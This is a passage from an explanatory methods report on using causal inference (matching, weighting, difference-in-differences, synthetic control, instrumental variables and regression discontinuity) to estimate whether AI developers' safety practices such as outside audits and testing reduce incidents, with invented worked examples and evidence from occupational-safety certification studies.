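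In the table, the propensity score is 0.8 for heavily used developers and 0.2 for lightly used ones. A heavily used non-adopter gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and a lightly used one gets 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. These weights make the two heavily used non-adopters count as eight companies and the eight lightly used ones count as two, which matches the mix among the adopters. Their weighted average is (8 × 14 + 2 × 3) / 10 = 11.8, and the estimated effect is 8.4 − 11.8 = −3.4, as before.

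Estimating the average effect on all 20 developers requires weights of 1 / e(X) for adopters and 1 / (1 − e(X)) for non-adopters, which give the method its name. Each weighted group then represents ten heavily used and ten lightly used developers. The weighted average is 6 for adopters and 8.5 for non-adopters, a difference of −2.5.

Weighting depends on a good model of adoption. An analyst could instead model harm, by using the non-adopters to predict the incident rate that a developer with characteristics X would have without the practice. Call that prediction m(X). Doubly robust estimation combines the two models:

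Adopters' rate without the practice = average of m(X) over adopters + (1/n) × sum over non-adopters of [e(X) / (1 − e(X))] × (Y − m(X))

Here n is the number of adopters and Y is a developer's observed rate. The last part uses the prediction errors for non-adopters to correct the predictions, giving the most weight to the non-adopters that most resemble adopters.

Suppose the analyst's model of harm wrongly predicts 12 for heavily used developers and correctly predicts 3 for lightly used ones. The average prediction for adopters is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 3 = 10.2, which alone would give an effect of −1.8. But the model's prediction is 2 too low for each heavily used non-adopter. Each has a weight of 4, so the correction is (4 × 2 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 1.6. Adding this to 10.2 gives 11.8, so the effect is again −3.4.

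Now suppose the model of harm is right and the model of adoption is wrong. The prediction errors average zero in each stratum, so weighting them doesn't change the estimate, which is still −3.4. The method therefore needs only one of the two models to be right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. For example, predicting 12 and 3 while assuming that every developer had a 50% chance of adopting gives −2.2. The method also doesn't correct for a confounder missing from X, because both models leave it out.

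### Characteristics that should stay out of the comparison

Rosenbaum and Rubin define X as measurements made before treatment, which is an important restriction. The review *Causal Inference* (2017) traces the warning against adjusting for variables measured after treatment back to the statistician William Cochran in 1957.

Matching on the capability of released models can hide the effect of a practice that works by limiting that capability. In an invented example, ten developers have equally capable models, each of which would cause incidents at a rate of 10 if released. Five of them commission outside testing, and the findings lead three of the five to release a more limited version with a rate of 4. Adopters average 6.4 and non-adopters 10, so testing reduced the adopters' average rate by 3.6. An analyst who matches on released capability will drop the three developers that limited their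 models, because no non-adopter released a similar one. The analyst will then compare the other two adopters with the five non-adopters, find a rate of 10 in both groups, and wrongly conclude that testing has no effect.

Adjusting for such a variable can also create a bias where there was none, as *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) notes. This is called collider bias because two causal arrows meet at the variable. Suppose an audit has no effect on harm, but either an audit or aggressive marketing is enough to make a company heavily used. Companies that market aggressively have 8 incidents per million user-months, and the others have 4. Half of the adopters and half of the non-adopters market aggressively, so both groups average 6. An analyst who looks only at companies that later became heavily used will include all the adopters, who average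 6, but only the non-adopters that market aggressively, who average 8. The audit will then appear to prevent 2 incidents per million user-months.

Use is also awkward because it is the denominator of the incident rate. If a practice drives away half of a developer's users and the rest have incidents as often as before, total harm halves while the rate stays the same. An analyst has to decide whether the study is about total harm or the incident rate.

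The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends adjusting for characteristics settled before adoption that directly or indirectly cause adoption, harm or both. It generally advises against adjusting for anything determined later. An exception is when a study aims to estimate a practice's direct effect. For example, estimating the effect of testing apart from any change in capability requires adjusting for that change.

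For AI developers, this means using user numbers and model capability from before adoption. A characteristic that both affects adoption and is affected by it, such as the share of business customers, can go into X if its value comes from before any preparation for the practice. A company that expects an auditor in December may start changing its models in September, and figures from November would then already include part of the effect.

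### When every frontier developer has adopted

Overlap fails when all developers of some kind make the same choice. If the two heavily used non-adopters in the table also adopted the practice, ten of the 12 adopters would have no comparable non-adopter. The data would still show a difference of −1 for the two lightly used adopters, but would provide no comparison for the other ten. Very large weights are a sign that overlap is close to failing. A non-adopter with a propensity score of 0.8 has a weight of 4, one with a score of 0.99 has a weight of 99, and at a score of 1 the formula divides by zero.

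The December agreement with the White House could soon bring the American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index to this point on outside auditing.

An analyst could then restrict the study to smaller developers, some of which have auditors and some of which don't. The result would apply to small developers, but it may not hold for the companies whose models can do the most damage.

Another option is to extrapolate, which regression software does without warning. Suppose non-adopters with a capability score of 10 have an incident rate of 3, and those with a score of 20 have a rate of 6. The frontier developers all score 40, have all adopted the practice, and have a rate of 15. A straight line through the non-adopters' figures predicts a rate of 12 at the frontier without the practice, so the practice seems to have raised the rate by 3. A curve that doubles every ten points fits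 the same figures equally well but predicts 24, so the practice seems to have lowered the rate by 9. There are no non-adopters at the frontier, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

The analyst could also compare deep audits with shallow ones. Frontier developers differ in how much access they give auditors and for how long, so overlap may exist there. This comparison would show what extra depth achieves, but not the effect of having any audit at all.

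### The evidence from a workplace safety standard

Researchers have used matching to study OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work that had far more adopters than AI safety practices have. It was introduced in 1999. To get a certificate, an organisation had to identify hazards, assess risks, set up controls and pass an independent audit, but it didn't have to reach any particular injury rate. In that respect it resembled an AI safety framework with outside verification.

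Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. The data cover 1995 to 2016. Workplaces that later obtained a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, so comparing the two groups only after certification would have exaggerated the benefit. Martin Cottam, who chairs the international committee for such standards, described an earlier version of the study in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022). In that version, each additional injury or illness case was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard within two years, and each case involving lost time with 36% lower odds.

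To separate the effect of certification from this selection, the researchers used propensity scores to find uncertified workplaces similar to the certified ones. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Certification reduced total injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. Combining the methods is stronger than using either alone because matching adjusts for measured differences, while comparing changes removes the effect of unmeasured differences that stay constant, such as a site's location or a long-standing habit of caution.

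The design leaves open why one of two similar workplaces sought a certificate and the other didn't. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for the certificate and replace dangerous machinery in the same year. Matching on earlier characteristics would miss this, and so would the comparison of changes, because it relies on the two groups following parallel trends without the certificate. The 20% also describes workplaces that volunteered, most of them already fairly safe, and a rule that forced dangerous ones to certify might achieve more or less. Finally, the estimate may rest on a fairly small number of sites. The certification bodies supplied about 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA, but BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300.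 The injury survey samples only some workplaces each year, which probably accounts for the gap. (LRQA and BSI both sell certification, so their enthusiasm for the result deserves some discount.)

An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), also found a benefit, on weaker evidence. It matched each of 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets with an average of 28 uncertified firms in the same industry with similar assets and profitability. The certified firms' record of safety violations improved significantly relative to the matched firms between two years before certification and the year of certification.

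Lo and colleagues did not match on past safety because they lacked the resources to collect safety records for every listed firm. They found afterwards that the matched firms had similar safety records, which supports the comparison. But their outcome was breaches of safety rules, which are discovered only if an inspector looks. Two years before certification, the certified firms had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries. At the certified firms' rate, a firm with 10,000 employees would have one violation in about 11 years, which leaves little room for improvement and makes any change hard to measure. The figures also cover whole firms, while a certificate may apply to only one site. The 2024 study improved on all of these points by using injuries at individual workplaces.

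The organisations that seek certification aren't always the safer ones. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 firms by Spain's National Institute of Occupational Safety and Health and found that certificates were most common in dangerous sectors such as building and metalworking. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Within building, certified firms had 105 and the others had 186. Adjusting for sector made the overall association between certification and fewer minor accidents stronger and statistically significant, much as stratification strengthened the result in the invented table. Firms in dangerous industries may therefore be more likely to seek certificates, and within an industry the safer firms may be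 more likely to. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether the certified builders were safer before they were certified.

*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) examined the successor standard by matching 652 certified Korean factories with 652 uncertified ones in the same size band. It found no significant difference in injuries or deaths, but the certified factories averaged 0.24 injuries and the others 0.33, a gap of about 27%. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and also with one larger than the American figure of 20%. The study had no data from before certification, and it dropped workplaces that had no suitable match.

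The most serious challenge to the American result comes from Denmark. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified safety system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Two years before certification, adopters already had 14% fewer severe accidents than the matched workplaces. Three years after certification, they had 15% fewer (95% confidence interval 3% to 25%). A further 20% reduction would have left them with about 31% fewer, well outside that interval, although the 14% figure is uncertain too. The researchers also found no reduction in reportable accidents overall. Differences between Danish and American workplaces, or in which accidents employers must report, might explain part of the conflict, but the two studies don't support a confident estimate that certification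 in general reduces accidents by 20%.

Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early gap. Safer workplaces may have chosen to certify, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for the audit. Lo and colleagues estimate that preparation takes six to 18 months, so they started their comparison two years before certification. If preparation does reduce accidents, the accident record from the year before certification is partly a result of the practice, and matching on it will remove some of the benefit from the estimate. Matching on an older record avoids this problem but may miss a recent change that led the workplace to apply. Anyone who matched AI developers on their incidents before an audit would face the same choice.

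## Comparing changes over time: difference-in-differences

Matching cannot adjust for characteristics that nobody has measured, such as safety culture. Comparing each developer with its own past removes the effect of those that stay constant. An unusually careful company was probably careful last year too, so its carefulness lowers its incident rate in both years and cancels out when an analyst subtracts one rate from the other. The same is true of its country and its founders' attitudes, if they stay constant. Adopters and non-adopters can have different incident rates, as long as their rates would have changed by the same amount without the practice.

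In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 software engineers at one company as they took up AI coding tools. Before they used the tools, early users were already submitting far more code changes than their colleagues, by nearly two standard deviations. Comparing users with non-users would have credited the tools with that lead. The researchers instead compared each engineer's output with their own earlier output, relative to colleagues whose use of AI didn't change in the same months. They found that output rose by about 12% when an engineer started using AI.

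### The two-by-two comparison

The simplest version has two groups and two periods. Write Y₁ for a developer's incident rate before adopters take up the practice and Y₂ for its rate afterwards. The estimate is the adopters' average change minus the non-adopters' average change:

DiD = E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | D = 0]

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the two assumptions that turn this into the effect on adopters. No anticipation means that the practice has no effect before it begins, so the adopters' Y₁ is the rate they would have had anyway. Changes that a company makes while preparing for an audit violate this, and the estimate misses whatever they achieved. Parallel trends means that, without the practice, the average rate would have changed equally in both groups:

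E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

To see why these are enough, replace each observed rate with the potential rate it reveals. Then subtract and add the adopters' missing rate, E[Y₂(0) | D = 1]:

DiD = ATT + (E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0])

The bracketed term equals the change in selection bias from the first period to the second, which is zero under parallel trends. The method therefore works however large the selection bias is, as long as it is the same in both periods.

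Here are some invented incident rates per million user-months:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Non-adopters | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2. Without the practice, adopters would have had the same fall of 1 as non-adopters and ended at 11.

That answer assumes that, without the practice, adopters' rate would have fallen by the same amount as non-adopters' rate. We could instead assume that it would have fallen by the same percentage. Non-adopters' rate fell by a sixth, so adopters' rate would have gone from 12 to 10, and the practice prevented only 1 incident per million user-months. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they can't both be true when the groups start far apart. If the non-adopters had a starting rate near 12, the two assumptions would give similar answers.

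### When a bad year prompts adoption

Now suppose that the adopters' usual rate was 10, and that 12 was a bad year that prompted them to adopt the practice. Without the practice, their rate would have returned to 10, minus the fall of 1 common to both groups, and ended at 9. It did end at 9, so the practice had no effect, but the estimate is still −2.

A year's incident rate is partly luck, so companies that act after an unusually bad year will tend to have a better one next, whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Economists call the pattern Ashenfelter's dip, after Ashenfelter's observation that workers' earnings often fell shortly before they joined a training programme. *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* (Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof that this kind of selection violates parallel trends when luck is independent from one period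 to the next. Trainees' earnings recover on average, while non-trainees' earnings slip because people who stayed out of the programme had slightly better luck than usual. Both changes make the training look more effective than it was.

How much the bad year biases the estimate depends on how long its causes last. If half of the extra 2 incidents would have persisted, adopters would have ended at 10 without the practice, so the true effect is −1. If all of it would have persisted, they would have ended at 11, and the estimate of −2 is correct. *Selection and parallel trends* generalizes this. For each kind of information that might drive adoption, it derives the conditions that incident rates must meet for parallel trends to hold however developers act on that information.

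| What adoption may depend on | What parallel trends then requires |
|---|---|
| Lasting traits, such as safety culture | The traits add the same amount to the average rate in both periods |
| Lasting traits and last period's shocks | Shocks persist in full, on average |
| Anything, including knowledge of next period's shocks | Every developer's rate would have changed by exactly the same amount |

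Difference-in-differences does not work for AI developers in the last row, and some probably belong there, since a company often knows before anyone else that its next model will be riskier.

The same paper shows that a wide starting gap makes the method fragile. In a simple linear case, the bias equals the size of the gap times the share of it that would have faded anyway. If adopters start at 12 and non-adopters at 6, and 10% of that gap would have faded anyway, the method shows a false benefit of 0.6. In a test against a randomised experiment on the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme, the difference-in-differences estimate missed the experimental result by a large and statistically significant margin. Adjusting for participants' characteristics narrowed the starting gap and reduced the error.

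Ignoring the year before adoption and starting from the usual level of 10 works if the bad year was luck. In the example, this gives (9 − 10) − (5 − 6) = 0. If the causes of the bad year would have lasted without adoption, the right answer is −2, and this method misses a real benefit.

Matching on last year's rate may not work either, as Zhang shows. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter both had a rate of 12, but the adopter's normal rate is 10 and the non-adopter's is 12. The adopter's rate would fall to 10 even without the practice, and we would wrongly attribute that drop of 2 incidents to the practice. Zhang proposes matching adopters with non-adopters that had similar records over many earlier periods, because luck averages out over a long record while lasting traits remain. Few AI developers have sold comparable products long enough to have such records.

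### Before and after, without a comparison group

If an analyst has figures only for adopters, the change from 12 to 9 combines the effect of the practice with the effects of everything else that changed between the two periods. A statistical test cannot separate the two, because it can show only whether the total change is larger than chance would produce.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, ran tests of this kind on 17 events in autonomous driving: eight regulatory actions, three fatal crashes, three company decisions and three launches or similar milestones. For each event, they compared the level of reported incidents in the six months before and after. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, which draws mostly on the press. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no statistically significant change for any of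 the 17 events.

This is weak evidence about whether the events mattered. The database held 75 incidents over 128 months, an average of three or four per six-month window, so even a halving of the risk would be hard to distinguish from chance. The direction of the changes was no more informative. Of the eight events the researchers expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a fall and four by a rise.

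In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended testing within nine days. The study lists the crash and the suspension as separate events, but because they happened in the same month they share one estimate, a fall in incidents of 0.68 standard deviations. The suspension may have caused the fall, but it may also have been regression to the mean, because incidents had been unusually frequent beforehand. For a federal policy of September 2017, the study estimates a rise of 1.97 standard deviations over the next six months, which is roughly the "before" period for Uber.

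The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Incidents in the database rose by 0.37 standard deviations as press coverage surged, while the collisions that Cruise had to report to California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. Even the official figures don't show that Cruise's cars had become safer, since the cars were off the road. Waymo, its main competitor, would be the natural comparison, but it may have gained passengers and press attention because Cruise had stopped operating, and this spillover would bias the comparison.

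Abraham and colleagues also tested 22 events related to deepfakes, comparing the three months before and after each one, and a few of these results were significant. Their measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020 and rose by 1.77 after Facebook's deepfake-detection competition in December 2019. They call these tests descriptive but say elsewhere in the paper that the TikTok policy worked. The evidence for that is thin, because the database recorded only about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in those years, so a typical three-month window held one incident or none. Risk in the three months before Facebook's competition was also 1.42 standard deviations below average, so some increase was likely whatever Facebook did.

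### Event studies and earlier trends

With several periods of data, an analyst can check whether adopters and non-adopters were moving together before adoption. The usual tool is an event-study plot. It counts time from each developer's adoption date and shows how far the gap between adopters and non-adopters in each period differs from the gap just before adoption. If the bad year in the earlier example followed several ordinary ones, the plot would contain these figures:

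| Years from adoption | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative to year −1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The earlier years show that the gap had merely returned to normal, but anyone who saw only years −1 and 0 would report a benefit of 2.

Parallel trends is an assumption about what would have happened after the adoption date if the adopters had not adopted, so flat earlier figures in a plot can support it but cannot confirm it. For example, a company might hire its first head of safety in the same month as its first outside testers. Even if its earlier record matched the non-adopters' perfectly, the estimated effect of the testers would include the effect of the new manager.

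The check can also miss an existing trend. If the gap was already shrinking by 1 a year, and the estimate of that drift had a standard error of 1, a conventional test at the 5% level would detect the drift only about 17% of the time, even though it is large enough to account for half of an estimated effect of −2. Roth and colleagues add that publishing only the studies that pass the test distorts the results further, because some of them passed by chance.

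They describe a better use of the earlier periods, which is to assume that without adoption the gap between the groups would have changed by no more than it ever did before. If the gap had never moved by more than 0.5 from one year to the next, an estimate of −2 would become a range from −2.5 to −1.5. In the table above, the gap moved by 2 in the year before adoption, so the range runs from −4 to 0 and includes the possibility of no effect.

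### Developers that adopt at different dates

Developers rarely adopt a practice all at once. For years researchers handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives every developer and every period its own intercept:

Y = developer's intercept + period's intercept + β × D + error

D is now 1 only in periods when the developer has the practice, and β is meant to estimate the practice's effect. With two groups and two periods, β equals the simple difference-in-differences estimate. When developers adopt the practice at different times, β can have the wrong sign. To illustrate this, suppose there are three developers, each of which would have a rate of 10 in every period without the practice.

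| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adopts in period 2 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| B, adopts in period 3 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| C, never adopts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The practice lowers A's rate by 1 at first and by 4 a period later, and it lowers B's by 1, for an average effect of −2. A regression using only A and B gives β = +0.5, so the practice appears to raise the rate even though it lowers it in every case.

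The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon worked out why, and *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) presents his result that β is a weighted average of all the two-by-two comparisons in the data. One compares A with B between periods 1 and 2, when only A adopts, and correctly gives −1. The other compares B with A between periods 2 and 3. B's rate falls by 1 while A's falls by 3, so the practice seems to raise B's rate by 2. A's rate falls because the benefit of a practice it already has is growing, but the regression uses that fall as the trend B would have followed without the practice. The two comparisons have equal weight here, so β is the average of −1 and +2, which is +0.5.

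The regression gives A's effect in period 3 a negative weight: 1 × (−1) − ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−1) = +0.5. As a result, the practice looks worse when A's eventual benefit is larger.

The problem disappears if the effect stays constant over time, even if it differs between developers. But *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) notes that constant effects are often implausible. An AI audit could do more good in its second year, as the developer fixes what the auditors found, or less, as new models replace the one they examined. Adding a developer that never adopts also helps. With C in the data, β is −1, which has the right sign but half the true size.

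Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a fix in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). For each group of developers that adopted together, the analyst measures the change from the last period before adoption to each later period, and compares it only with the change among developers that have not yet adopted. In the table, this gives separate estimates of −1 and −4 for A and −1 for B. The analyst then averages these estimates using weights chosen in advance. Equal weights give −2.

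Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham found a related problem in event-study plots. When adoption dates vary, an ordinary regression can mix effects from other periods into the estimate for each period, so the plot may show a trend before adoption that never existed. They propose a similar remedy, which is to estimate each adoption group's path separately and then average the paths.

Both repairs need to compare against developers that haven't yet adopted the practice. Without C, they can estimate only A's effect in period 2, because all the remaining developers have adopted by period 3.

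Two recent papers tested how often the choice of method changes a published result. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. Switching to newer methods reversed the estimate's sign in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the method. Much of that was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, did the same for 40 papers from two business journals and found reversals in 18.0% and 25.1% of comparisons.

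AI developers look more like the business sample. Proserpio found most of the disagreement in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in studies where every unit eventually adopts. A dataset of AI companies could easily have both entry and exit and universal adoption. The newer methods are also less precise, with standard errors 30% to 61% larger on average in Proserpio's sample, and estimates from a study of nine companies would already be imprecise.

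### When only one developer adopts

When only one developer adopts a practice, there may be no single competitor similar enough to compare it with. Synthetic control, which Alberto Abadie and other economists developed, builds a comparison from several competitors. The analyst looks for the weighted average of non-adopters that best matches the adopter's record before adoption, then uses the same weights to estimate how the adopter would have done without the practice.

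| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 10 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Non-adopter P | 12 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Non-adopter Q | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Half P, half Q | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

In these invented figures, an equal mix of P and Q matches the adopter exactly for three years. The mix then has a rate of 8 and the adopter has 6, so the estimated effect is −2.

This relaxes parallel trends in a useful way. A new technique for defeating safeguards might harm P three times as much as Q. Most versions of synthetic control, Zhang notes, assume a linear factor model, in which shared shocks like this one can affect each developer by a different amount. A mix that has tracked the adopter through many such shocks probably has about the same sensitivity to them. But three years is a short record, and with eight non-adopters to combine, an analyst can often match three figures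 by luck. Nor can any average of non-adopters reach an adopter whose rate is higher than all of theirs, which may well be true of the developer with the most capable model. (Judging whether a gap of 2 at one company exceeds chance is a separate difficulty, covered in the next section but one.)

### New models, packages of practices and withdrawals

All these methods remove differences that stay constant, but little at an AI developer stays constant. A company may replace its main model several times in two years, so comparing it with its own past can mean comparing two different products. The problem is worst for testing before release, because the first tested model is always a new one, so the estimate combines the effect of the testing with the effect of the new model. Non-adopters can show how the adopter would have changed without the testing only if they released similarly improved models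 at about the same time.

He and colleagues faced this problem in their study of software engineers. Three major models came out during the study, and the usage logs didn't record which one an engineer was using, so the researchers could not separate the models' effects. Practices that can begin midway through a model's life, such as a bug bounty or monitoring, are easier to study because the analyst can compare the months just before and after the practice begins, while the same model is on sale.

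A practice that covers only some of a company's products allows another comparison. Google has sent its Pro models to outside testers but not its Flash models. An analyst could subtract the change in incidents for the untested line from the change for the tested line, then subtract the same difference between the larger and smaller models of a developer that tests neither. Economists call this triple differences. In an invented example, incidents fall from 12 to 9 for the adopter's tested line and from 7 to 6 for its untested line, a difference of −2 between the two changes. Incidents fall from 8 to 6.5 for the non-adopter's larger model and from 5 to 4.5 for its smaller one, a difference of −1. The estimated effect is −2 − (−1) = −1.

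*Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) explains that this design lets the adopter and non-adopter follow different trends. It requires only that, without the practice, the gap between the two product lines would have changed by the same amount at both developers. It will understate the benefit if the adopter uses what testers find in one line to fix the other.

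Developers also tend to adopt several practices together. The signatories of the White House agreement, for example, promised the auditor, new controls and a board committee. Difference-in-differences could at best estimate the effect of the whole package. Estimating the auditor's effect separately would require some developers that hired an auditor without adopting the other practices, or that adopted them at a different time. He and colleagues had the same problem when the company's technology chief set a target of doubling output with AI. The target applied to everyone from the same date, so they could not distinguish its direct effect from that of anything else that changed across the company that month. They could estimate the effect of using AI because engineers started using it at different times.

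Some developers withdraw practices, as several did when they weakened their pledges to pause. Baker and colleagues handle this by classifying each unit by its whole history of adoption. With three periods and no adopters in the first, there are four possible histories: never adopting, adopting in period 2 and continuing, adopting in period 2 and stopping, and adopting in period 3. With eight periods there are 128 possible histories, far more than the number of frontier developers.

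Analysts can reduce the number by assuming that a practice affects harm only while it is in place. This assumption is doubtful for a bug bounty, because flaws that the company fixed in June stay fixed after it closes the bounty in July. The months after July then look safe without the bounty, so the estimate understates what the bounty achieved. But if the company replaces the model in August, the old fixes may no longer matter. Analysts can also count a developer as an adopter from the day it first adopts the practice, whatever it does later. This measures the effect of ever adopting the practice, including any later retreat from it.

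Why a developer drops a practice can also bias the estimate. If it drops the practice because its next model is too risky to comply, incidents will rise afterward even if the practice never prevented any, and an analyst comparing the two periods will wrongly conclude that the practice worked.

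## Using outside events: natural experiments, instruments and thresholds

Matching and difference-in-differences both analyse adoption decisions that developers made, so both can fail when a company adopts a practice because of something it privately knows about its next model. Design-based economists therefore hold that only variation in adoption that developers did not choose can separate the effect of a practice from the effect of being the kind of company that adopts it.

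A natural experiment is an outside event that, like a lottery, changes adoption for reasons unrelated to a developer's own risk. Suppose a public institute offers free outside testing, 20 developers apply, and the institute has staff for only 10, so it draws lots. This removes selection bias on average. The draw is still unrelated to risk even if some winners decline the offer and some losers pay for testing themselves.

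The approach also makes the main assumption easier to investigate. Matching requires an assumption about all of each developer's reasons for its decision, whereas an analyst who relies on a new law has only one event to examine. The analyst can use public records to check who proposed the law, when companies learned of it and what else began on the same day.

### Instruments and the Wald ratio

An instrument is a variable that shifts adoption and affects harm only through adoption. In this invented example, a rule rewards developers that use outside testing, and Z is 1 for developers that the rule covers and 0 for the rest. Adoption is 40% without the rule and 80% with it. The average incident rate is 10 per million user-months without the rule and 9 with it. The Wald ratio, which takes its name from the statistician Abraham Wald, divides the difference in harm by the difference in adoption:

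Effect = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]) = (9 − 10) / (0.8 − 0.4) = −2.5

The rule changed the behaviour of only 40% of developers. To lower the overall average by 1, testing must have lowered the rate at those developers by 2.5. The table shows one set of figures that would produce these averages.

| | Share of developers | Rate without the rule | Rate with the rule |
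|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt either way | 40% | 12 | 12 |
| Adopt only under the rule | 40% | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never adopt | 20% | 6 | 6 |
| All | 100% | 10 | 9 |

Where the rule doesn't apply, adopters have a rate of 12 and non-adopters average 8.7, so a simple comparison makes testing look harmful. The Wald ratio avoids this error because it compares all developers under the rule with all developers outside it, whether or not they adopted testing.

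Angrist and Imbens worked out in 1994 when this reasoning is valid. The rule must change adoption (relevance), which an analyst can check. It must also apply to developers as if by chance. The other two conditions, exclusion and monotonicity, are harder to verify.

Exclusion means that the rule affects harm only through the practice. Suppose the rule also protects whistleblowers, and this alone lowers the rate at covered developers by 0.4. Testing then accounts for only 0.6 of the fall of 1, so its true effect is −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5, but the analyst still reports −1 / 0.4 = −2.5. Dividing by 0.4 turns an error of 0.4 in the numerator into an error of 1 in the estimate.

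Monotonicity means the rule doesn't lead any developer to abandon the practice. This could fail if, for example, a company cancels a demanding voluntary arrangement with outside testers once the law requires something easier. Suppose half of all developers adopt the practice because of the rule and each prevents 2 incidents per million user-months, while a tenth drop it because of the rule and each has 8 more. Adoption still rises by 40 percentage points, but the average incident rate falls by only 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.2. Dividing the change in the incident rate by the change in adoption gives −0.5, although the practice prevents at least 2 incidents per million user-months at every developer whose choice changed.

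Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate covers only developers whose choice the instrument changed (the middle row of the table). Economists call it a local average treatment effect. It generally differs from the effect on all adopters, because half of the adopters under the rule would have adopted anyway, and nobody observes their rate without the practice. The economist Angus Deaton has objected that the question researchers answer then depends on the instrument they use. Imbens replied that a credible answer for some units is better than none. The −2.5 is useful to a legislator considering a similar rule because it estimates the effect on the companies that such a rule would influence. It would be a poor guide to a stricter rule that also reached the 20% that never adopt.

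### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes adoption. If the rule had raised adoption only from 40% to 44%, a fall in incidents from 10 to 9.9 would give the same estimate of −2.5, but a rise from 10 to 10.1, which could easily happen by chance, would give +2.5. The estimate would also multiply any direct effect of the rule on harm by 25.

The adoption figures are also subject to chance, and a denominator close to zero can make the ratio enormous or reverse its sign. The usual confidence intervals are then unreliable. When analysts combine many weak instruments, the estimate also moves towards the biased simple comparison they were trying to avoid.

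A common guideline is that the F-statistic for the instrument's effect on adoption should be above 10. Suppose five of ten developers are under the rule, and four of those five adopt the practice, compared with two of the other five. Adoption is 80% in one group and 40% in the other, as in the example, but the F-statistic is only 1.6. With the same percentages, it would take about 52 developers to reach 10. Researchers who have used instruments to study voluntary safety programmes in the chemical industry had data on far more firms. Analysts can compute confidence intervals that stay valid however weak the instrument is, but these may be so wide that they include every plausible effect.

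### Legal thresholds

A law that applies only above a certain size is another outside event that researchers can use. California, New York and Illinois all use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its developer is a frontier developer. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

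Regression discontinuity compares developers just above a threshold with developers just below it. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, but only the first has the extra duties that apply above $500 million. The comparison is valid if nothing else that affects harm jumps at the threshold, even if large and small companies differ in general. If some developers below the threshold have already adopted the practice, the analyst divides the jump in harm by the jump in adoption, which gives a Wald ratio. In an invented example, adoption jumps from 60% to 100% and the incident rate drops from 8 to 7.2, so the estimated effect of adoption is −0.8 / 0.4 = −2.

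Too few AI developers have revenue near the $500 million threshold for this method to work well. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that California's law covers only a handful of firms. An analyst could include more companies by widening the band to between $100 million and $2.5 billion, but this would bring back the differences in size that the method was meant to avoid. Fast growth adds to the problem, because a company whose revenue triples every year might go from $200 million to $600 million without ever reporting a figure close to $500 million. It would also expect to cross the threshold and might prepare beforehand.

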